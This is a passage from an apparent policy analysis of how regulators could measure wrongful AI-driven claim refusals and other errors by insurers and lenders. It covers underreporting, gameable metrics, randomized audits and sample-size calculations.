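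An independent review of the files helps narrow this down. In 2022 the US health department's inspector general published a review of a sample of Medicare Advantage denials from June 2019, and found that 13% of the denied requests had met Medicare's coverage rules. Applied to the 2023 total, that would be

$$3{,}200{,}000 \times 0.13 = 416{,}000$$

The number of wrong denials was therefore probably much nearer the bottom of the range. It may still be well above the number that appeals corrected, which may be less than 306,000. Some of the 306,000 reversals came after a doctor sent in missing documents, and in those cases the denial may have been reasonable on the evidence the insurer had.

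The gap can be far wider where fewer people appeal. Insurers selling plans through HealthCare.gov, the federal marketplace, denied 19% of in-network claims in 2023, according to KFF. Patients appealed fewer than 1% of these denials, and insurers reversed 44% of those appealed. That is fewer than 440 reversals per 100,000 denials. If 5% of the denials were wrong, appeals would have revealed fewer than one in eleven of the 5,000 errors.

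None of these figures separates decisions that AI influenced from the rest. Since March 2026, a federal rule has required many health insurers to publish denial and appeal rates for advance approval requests, but not to report which decisions involved AI. Patients can therefore compare insurers' denial rates but can't tell whether software explains the difference.

### The errors that leave no record

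Suppose again that 500 of the claims agent's 10,000 yearly refusals are wrong and that one in ten of those customers complains. The insurer corrects 60% of these complaints itself, and a quarter of the remaining customers go to the ombudsman, who upholds every case:

$$500 \times 0.10 \times 0.40 \times 0.25 = 5$$

The ombudsman's records would contain 1% of the errors, perhaps with nothing to connect them to AI. The insurer's own complaint files would contain 10%. These rates are invented, but even moderate rates would leave most of the errors out of the records.

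Wrong approvals are even less visible. If the agent also wrongly pays 1% of the 70,000 claims it approves, it makes 700 errors, but customers rarely complain about being overpaid. In lending, the same problem takes longer to appear. A borrower whom the bank should have refused has little reason to complain about getting the loan, and if they default two years later, the bank records a credit loss rather than an AI error. An agent could therefore approve nearly everything and still receive few complaints.

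Even a complete list of errors would not give an error rate without exposure, the number of decisions in which an error could have occurred. Suppose one insurer discloses 10 errors in 5,000 claims decided by its AI agent, and another discloses 40 in 80,000. Their error rates are 0.2% and 0.05%, so the second insurer has the better system despite its higher error count. The last column of the table gives the best available exposure figure for each count.

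| Source | What starts a record | Does it identify AI? | Exposure figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU technology incidents | A firm classifies an incident as major | No | Number of firms |
| UK operational incidents | A firm judges an incident serious enough to report | Not as a category | Number of firms |
| AI Act reports (not yet started for finance) | A developer learns of a serious incident | Yes | Number of registered high-risk systems |
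| Public databases | Someone submits a case or the press covers one | Yes | None |
| UK ombudsman cases | A customer pursues a complaint beyond the firm | Only if someone mentions it | All complaints |
| US health denials and appeals | An insurer denies care or payment | No | Requests or claims |

Only one of the sources counts decisions, and it doesn't identify AI. Combining it with the sources that do identify AI would not solve this, because they cover different firms, countries and kinds of harm.

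### How frequent and how severe?

There may be few confirmed cases because AI systems make few harmful decisions, which is plausible given how many were still pilots or assistants in 2025, or because they make many that nobody traces back to them. The ombudsman's experience is some evidence against widespread harm that UK customers recognised as caused by AI by early 2026, but it provides little evidence about harm they didn't recognise.

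Recorded cases are probably more severe than typical ones, because journalists prefer dramatic stories and official reports have high thresholds. Less severe cases may still cause more harm in total. If the agent wrongly refused 500 claims worth £400 each, customers would lose £200,000, ten times the loss of the woman whose £20,000 car was stolen, and perhaps no newspaper would cover any single case.

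The data also lack a human comparison, because no public database collects the mistakes of human claims handlers. If an insurer replaced its handlers with an AI agent that made half as many errors, its customers would be better off, but the number of recorded AI incidents could only go up.

### When a new rule brings more reports

Counts of reported incidents can be a misleading measure of danger, because they depend on how much firms report as well as on how much goes wrong. Financial firms reported 69 cyber incidents to the FCA in 2017 and 819 the following year, according to MoneyAge's *FCA sees huge rise in cyber incident reports*. Firms probably began reporting incidents they had previously kept to themselves, since it is hard to believe that incidents became 12 times as common in a year. By 2025/26 the number had fallen to 63, according to Insurance Age's *Cyber incidents flagged to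 FCA plummet in past four years*, even though the FCA said in March 2026 that attacks on the sector were becoming more frequent.

A successful rule can even make the figures look worse. Suppose that AI systems cause 100 serious faults a year and firms report 20% of them. A new rule raises the reporting rate to 60%, and the extra attention leads firms to prevent 30 of the faults:

$$100 \times 0.20 = 20 \qquad\qquad 70 \times 0.60 = 42$$

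Reports more than double while faults fall by 30%, so a minister who saw only the reports might conclude that the rule had failed.

Something like this may well happen in the UK after March 2027. The FCA's *Operational Incident and Third Party Reporting* (2026) says that many firms had been reporting incidents several days after detecting them. The FCA has now given firms a single form and a clear timetable. Some of the firms it consulted thought the draft thresholds were vague enough to cause over-reporting. The FCA tightened the wording but declined to set numerical thresholds, so two firms could still judge the same incident differently.

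The EU total could rise for an even simpler reason. The European authorities left out about 15% of the major incidents that firms notified in 2025, because no final report had arrived by 5 February 2026, and they plan to help national supervisors chase overdue reports. If every firm had filed on time and none had downgraded its incident, the total would have been

$$\frac{3{,}383}{0.85} \approx 3{,}980$$

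That is an increase of about 18% without a single additional failure.

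## What evidence would show that the rules reduce risk?

The most convincing evidence would show that customers of firms subject to a rule lose less to AI errors than customers of similar firms that are not. An evaluator would also need to know what the rule changed inside the firms, to explain why losses fell or didn't. No supervisor appears to have published a study of this kind on AI decisions in finance, and the reviews now planned mostly measure other things.

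### From a rule to a customer's loss

Suppose a supervisor requires a human handler to approve every refusal that the motor insurer's AI agent proposes. To reduce risk, the rule first has to change the insurer's conduct, so that it hires handlers and gives them time to read the files. The handlers then have to catch wrong refusals, and customers have to receive money they would otherwise have lost. If the handlers approve every refusal within seconds, the insurer has obeyed the rule but no customer is better off.

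More supervision may not reduce harm. *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2018) describes an experiment in India in which an environmental regulator increased its inspections of randomly chosen factories. Inspectors became more than twice as likely to visit these factories and to cite them for breaking pollution standards, but the factories' average emissions did not fall significantly. A supervisor that counted only its reviews of AI systems could likewise fail to notice that risk had not fallen.

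### Five measures and how firms could game them

| Link in the chain | Measure | How a firm could game it |
|---|---|---|
| Firm's conduct | Share of overrides that proved right | Override only obvious errors |
| Firm's conduct | Time to detect and stop a fault | Start the clock at the first complaint |
| Decision quality | Wrongful refusals found by blind audit | Record refusals as withdrawn claims |
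| Harm to customers | Redress paid | Offer small payments that close the complaint |
| Harm to customers and the firm | Losses per 100,000 decisions | Count every step as a decision |

An override counts as correct if an independent assessor reaches the same decision as the handler. If a handler overrides the agent ten times, always on obvious errors, 100% of the overrides are correct even if the handler accepts 90 other wrong suggestions. The evaluator therefore also has to check some of the suggestions the handler accepted.

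The second measure depends on the date from which the insurer starts counting. Suppose the agent begins misreading an exclusion on 1 January, the first complaint arrives on 10 March and the insurer stops the agent on 12 March. The insurer could report two days, counted from the complaint, but the correct figure is 70, counted from the first misreading. An insurer that never finds its faults has nothing to report, so a supervisor could also ask for drills in which someone plants a fault in a test copy of the system and times the response.

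In a blind audit, assessors decide old claims again from the original documents, without knowing the outcome or whether the agent or a handler decided. This is probably the most useful of the five measures, because it finds errors that customers never complained about. The sample should come from all claims that the insurer closed without full payment, because otherwise the insurer could hide doubtful refusals under another label. Weiss Ratings' *Auto Physical Damage* gives a US national average of 23.31% of claims closed without payment in 2024, so this group is large. Many of those claims were presumably invalid or too small to exceed the customer's excess, so the figure isn't an error rate.

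It also matters who chooses and pays the assessors. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes an earlier experiment in India. Auditors whom factories chose and paid systematically reported emissions just below the legal limit. Auditors reported more truthfully when the researchers assigned them at random, paid them from a central fund and checked some of their work, and the factories they audited then polluted less. A supervisor should similarly choose both the claims and the assessors.

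Total redress is the hardest measure to interpret, because a firm may pay more when it makes more errors or when it corrects more of them. The share of wrongful losses that customers get back is a better measure. If the evaluator estimates from the audit that customers lost £200,000, and the insurer has repaid £50,000, the share is 25%. The insurer could still inflate this figure by counting goodwill payments for slow service, so the evaluator should match payments to particular wrong decisions.

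Losses per 100,000 decisions allow comparisons between firms of different sizes, provided they count decisions in the same way. Suppose errors in the agent's 80,000 decisions cost £400,000. That is £500,000 per 100,000 decisions:

$$\frac{£400{,}000}{80{,}000} \times 100{,}000 = £500{,}000$$

If the insurer counted each of the agent's 20 steps as a decision, the figure would fall to £25,000. One claim should therefore count as one decision. The losses should also include those that customers bear.

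### Comparing firms under a rule with firms outside it

Even accurate measures can't isolate a rule's effect if other conditions change at the same time. According to August minutes from the NAIC, Edin Imsirovic of AM Best told US regulators about a review of more than 177,000 agent tools by the UK's AI Security Institute. The review found that the number of servers able to execute payments had grown from about 46 to more than 1,200 in a year. A comparison of insurers before and after a rule would partly measure changes like this one.

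Staggered dates help with that problem. Suppose country A applies a rule in 2027 and country B waits until 2029. Between 2026 and 2028, wrongful refusals fall from 2.0% to 1.5% of all refusals in A and from 2.1% to 1.8% in B. The estimated effect of the rule is the difference between the two changes:

$$(1.5 - 2.0) - (1.8 - 2.1) = -0.2 \text{ percentage points}$$

The other 0.3 points of A's improvement probably came from better models, which B's insurers also had. The main weakness of this comparison is that models may improve at different speeds in the two countries. For instance, if the rule led A's insurers to delay buying a better model, the comparison would include the delay in the rule's effect. That is correct for measuring the rule's overall effect, but misleading for judging whether its controls work.

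US states adopted the NAIC's model bulletin at different times, so researchers can compare states that had adopted it with states that hadn't. However, a national insurer may well run the same claims agent under the same controls in every state. The bulletin would then improve decisions even in states that never adopted it, and the comparison would understate its effect. Singapore's phased dates are less useful because they are the same for every firm.

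Researchers could also compare firms just above and below a size threshold. When the FCA raised its thresholds for stricter accountability requirements in April 2026, some firms left the stricter group while slightly larger ones stayed in it. The comparison could be unreliable because there may be very few firms near a threshold, and some may have deliberately stayed below it. The result would also be a poor guide to the largest banks.

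A supervisor could get a better comparison by choosing at random which insurers to examine. If it oversees 200 insurers and has enough staff to review the AI systems of 40, it could draw the 40 by lot, then audit refused claims at both those insurers and the other 160 a year later. It could still examine any insurer that worried it, but would have to leave those insurers out of the comparison. Insurers may change their behaviour only while someone is watching. Mondaq published legal advice that described the NAIC's pilot as "a de facto early exam-style inquiry", and insurers that follow such advice will prepare carefully. The audit should therefore cover claims decided well after the review ended. The comparison would measure the effect of being examined, which may be much larger than the effect of publishing a rule.

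Firms can run their own trials of delegation levels. Whenever the motor insurer's agent is about to refuse a claim, software could randomly let the refusal stand or send the claim to a handler for a fresh decision. Random assignment makes the two groups of claims similar, and both face the same model on the same days. The trial fairly tests that version of the agent at that insurer, but an update halfway through could change the result. Handlers may also take more care because they know about the trial. The insurer should pay any customer whose claim the audit finds was wrongly refused, whichever group it was in.

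### How many refusals an audit needs

Suppose 2.0% of refusals are wrong without the rule and 1.5% with it. The evaluator wants an 80% chance of detecting a fall of this size, known as 80% power, and accepts a 5% chance of finding a difference when none exists. The number of refusals to audit in each group is

$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2 \times (0.02 \times 0.98 + 0.015 \times 0.985)}{(0.02 - 0.015)^2} \approx 10{,}800$$

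The 1.96 comes from the 5% significance level and the 0.84 from the 80% power. Two equal groups need about 21,600 refusals in total, but the motor insurer's agent makes only 10,000 a year. Even if the insurer audited every refusal, the trial would take more than two years, and the agent would probably change in that time. With one year of refusals, the insurer could reliably detect only a larger fall, from 2.0% to about 1.3%.

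The formula also assumes that errors are independent, which they aren't when one system makes all of an insurer's decisions. Suppose each group consists of 20 insurers with 540 audited refusals each, and that insurers' true error rates typically differ from the average by 0.6 percentage points. The share of the total variation that comes from differences between insurers is

$$\rho = \frac{0.006^2}{0.02 \times 0.98} \approx 0.0018$$

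This looks tiny, but it roughly doubles the sample that the evaluator needs:

$$1 + (540 - 1) \times 0.0018 \approx 2.0$$

Each group now needs about 21,500 refusals from 40 insurers. Auditing twice as many refusals at the original 20 insurers would help very little, because the extra refusals would come from the same systems. If the differences between insurers are fairly stable, an evaluator can reduce the problem by also auditing each insurer before the rule starts and comparing the changes.

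A small pilot can therefore test a questionnaire but not the effect of a rule. Hilton reported in December 2025 that ten insurers were set to join the NAIC's pilot. With five insurers in each group and the same spread of error rates, a simple comparison could reliably detect only a fall of at least about 1.1 percentage points, even if assessors read every refusal.

Assessors' mistakes increase the number of refusals that must be audited. If assessors miss 30% of the wrongful refusals, the measured rates are 1.4% and 1.05%, and each group needs about 15,500 refusals before any allowance for shared systems. If they also mark 1% of the correct refusals as wrongful, the number rises to about 28,500. Having two assessors decide each claim separately, with a third to settle disagreements, could therefore save money overall by reducing the number of refusals needed.

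### Why serious incidents take years to count

Serious incidents are rare, so they provide evidence slowly. Suppose a group of firms without a rule has ten a year and a similar group under the rule has five. With the same power and significance level, the number of years of data that each group needs is

$$T = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2 \times (10 + 5)}{(10 - 5)^2} \approx 4.7$$

Confirming that a rule has halved the number of serious incidents would take almost five years, or about 2.4 years with groups twice as large. The calculation assumes that incidents happen independently, so confirmation would take longer if one supplier's faulty update could cause incidents at several firms at once. Any change in how readily firms report incidents would also distort the comparison.

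An evaluator could find out sooner whether the rules reduce risk from audited refusals and from drills that time how quickly firms stop a fault. This evidence is weaker for the rare disasters that some of the rules are meant to prevent. An insurer that makes few ordinary errors may still have no working way to shut down its agent, though a drill should reveal that.

### Evaluations planned or under way

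EIOPA has committed to reviewing national supervisors' practices from August 2027, two years after it published its Opinion on AI, to judge whether they have converged. It might find, for example, that one country's supervisor asks insurers to test their claims agents for errors while another's asks only for a policy document. The review is not designed to find out whether customers are better off, and supervisors could all converge on an ineffective check.

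EIOPA's *Impact Assessment of Opinion on AI governance and risk management* (2025) lists two objectives: to reduce AI's risks while maximising its benefits, and to make supervision more consistent. The planned review covers only the second. The assessment gives no figures for the Opinion's costs or benefits, and its section on monitoring and evaluation contains no baseline or target. The assessment does predict that supervisors will need to intervene less often as insurers comply. EIOPA could check whether interventions fall, but they would also fall if supervisors stopped looking for problems.

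The European actuaries' association (AAE, 2025) supports the review and expects EIOPA's further work to reduce ambiguity about definitions. EIOPA published the Opinion for the whole EU on one day, so researchers cannot compare countries with and without it. They could instead compare insurers under strict and relaxed supervision if the review records how strictly each supervisor applies the Opinion, though EIOPA has not announced this use of the review. They would have to allow for the possibility that supervisors are stricter where problems are worse.

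US regulators surveyed the companies in the NAIC's pilot until the end of September to improve the questionnaire. Insurance Journal's *California Seeks Insurer Input on AI Use, Public Workshop Planned* (2026) reported in November that the state's insurance department was asking insurers how they use AI. Neither exercise has a comparison group, but both could help establish a baseline if regulators asked about errors before stricter rules take effect.

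Most authorities don't collect data often enough to follow a rule's effects closely. The Financial Stability Board's *Monitoring Adoption of Artificial Intelligence and Related Vulnerabilities in the Financial Sector* (2025) reports survey responses from 28 authorities. Fewer than half collected AI monitoring data every year, and none did so more often. Most reporting was voluntary, so it leaves out firms that prefer not to answer. Authorities also found it hard to identify AI-related events in their general incident data.

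### The minimum data

Supervisors could learn a lot from six items a year. The table shows what the motor insurer might report.

| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Decisions, by outcome and delegation level | 70,000 paid and 10,000 refused by the agent alone, 20,000 referred to handlers |
| Overrides | 500 by handlers, with 50 audited and 35 found right |
| Faults | One, with dates for when it began, when staff found it and when they stopped it, and 310 claims affected |
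| Blind audit | 540 refusals checked, 11 wrong |
| Money | Estimated losses from wrong decisions, and the amount repaid to customers |
| System | Supplier, model version and date of each material change |

The audit should also include a smaller sample of paid claims, because an insurer could otherwise eliminate wrongful refusals by paying every claim. The first item should separately list claims that customers abandoned.

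The audit in the table found an error rate of 2.0%, but with only 540 refusals the true rate could plausibly be between about 1% and 3.6%. That range is too wide to justify ranking insurers or fining one that seems slightly worse than average. The figures become informative when the supervisor combines results from many insurers, or from several years at one insurer.

The NAIC's draft questionnaire from August would supply only some of this. Insurers would report the number of AI systems and models in each area of business, and whether each high-risk model automates decisions, suggests them or only provides information. The questionnaire has no column for the number of decisions, so it would not supply the missing exposure figures. Adding one would greatly improve it. Insurers would also describe how they find and resolve errors, but they would not be asked to count wrongful refusals or overrides.

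US motor insurers already report data that could support a rough comparison of delegation levels. NAIC's *Private Passenger Auto Data Call & Definitions* (2026) calls for separate figures on digital, hybrid and non-digital handling for several types of claim. NAIC (2024) training material dates these questions to 2023, so a few years of data should exist. A lower refusal rate for digital claims would be weak evidence that software treats customers better, because a digital claim isn't necessarily one that AI decided and insurers probably send simpler claims through digital channels.

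European insurers should have some of the data too. In its Opinion, EIOPA expects them to monitor the outcomes of AI systems regularly, audit them where appropriate and measure performance with metrics such as accuracy. But there is no common definition, and insurers have no duty to send the results to someone who can compare them.

Agreeing on definitions can take years. US regulators missed their June deadline for defining the data they wanted on accelerated underwriting, in which life insurers use data and algorithms to approve applicants faster. InsuranceNewsNet's *‘Regrettable’: NAIC To Delay Accelerated Underwriting Reporting Until 2024* reports that this delayed data collection by a year. Supervisors could avoid some of this delay by starting with counts that need little interpretation, such as claims closed without payment or human involvement.

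### Cost and confidentiality

The audit would be the main expense. If two assessors each spend 20 minutes on each of 540 refusals, they need 360 hours in total. At about £33 an hour, the handlers' pay in the earlier examples, that costs about £12,000 a year, and experienced assessors would cost more. This is a small sum for an insurer that handles 100,000 claims, but it could be a burden for one that handles 2,000. A supervisor could audit a few files from each small firm and publish only the combined result.

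Most of the other items should be fairly easy to collect from a claims system that logs decisions properly. Authorities that answered the Financial Stability Board's survey recommended asking a few high-value questions, partly to improve response rates. AAE wants requirements for documentation and long-term data storage to be proportionate. Assessors can decide a claim again from the customer's documents, so an evaluation doesn't need every insurer to preserve every model for years.

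Confidentiality is a harder problem, because a firm that reports 310 wrongly decided claims may be giving evidence to people who want to sue it. That gives it a reason to look less carefully for errors. Under the NAIC's draft, answers would stay confidential as far as each state's law allows. Eastland (2026) reported in *White House Urges Easing Liability to Encourage AI Disclosure* that officials on President Trump's AI task force want agencies to go further and ease liability for companies that disclose.

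Some protection seems reasonable, because supervisors need honest figures more than they need a few extra penalties, but it should not cover money owed to customers. A law could stop claimants from using the report itself in court while still requiring the insurer to reopen all 310 claims. Supervisors could publish totals without naming firms, but should tell one another which suppliers' models were at fault.

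### Results that would count against the rules

A supervisor should publish its criteria for failure before the study starts. Otherwise its officials could take more overrides as proof that review works, and fewer overrides as proof that the AI has improved.

The clearest evidence against a rule would be a large study that found no fall in wrongful refusals. With 10,800 independent refusals in each group and an error rate of 2% in both, the margin of error on the difference is about 0.4 percentage points, so the study would rule out an improvement larger than that. With 1,000 in each group, the margin is about 1.2 points, so the same finding would be very weak evidence against the rule.

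A rule could also reduce wrongful refusals and still fail overall if insurers paid more invalid claims, took months longer to decide or wore customers down until they abandoned their claims. Cost matters too. If the wrongful refusal rate fell from 2.0% to 1.5%, the motor insurer would wrongly refuse 50 fewer customers each year. Ten extra handlers would cost £500,000 a year, or £10,000 for each refusal prevented. To justify that cost, the rule's defenders would need evidence, for example from drills, that it also limits the damage from rare, large faults.

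Some results would count against one type of rule but not others. If handlers reviewed every refusal carefully and the error rate stayed the same, that would be a reason to drop compulsory review, but not to remove a cap on how many claims an agent may decide in an hour. If agents working alone made fewer errors than handlers, including in drills and after updates, a requirement for human approval would harm customers.

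The same data could settle part of an argument between insurers and EIOPA. The industry federation Insurance Europe asked EIOPA to delete any expectations that go beyond existing law or label them as suggestions. The federation would have a good case if insurers that met those expectations made as many wrongful refusals as similar insurers that didn't. If the insurers that met them made clearly fewer, EIOPA would have a reason to make some of the expectations binding.
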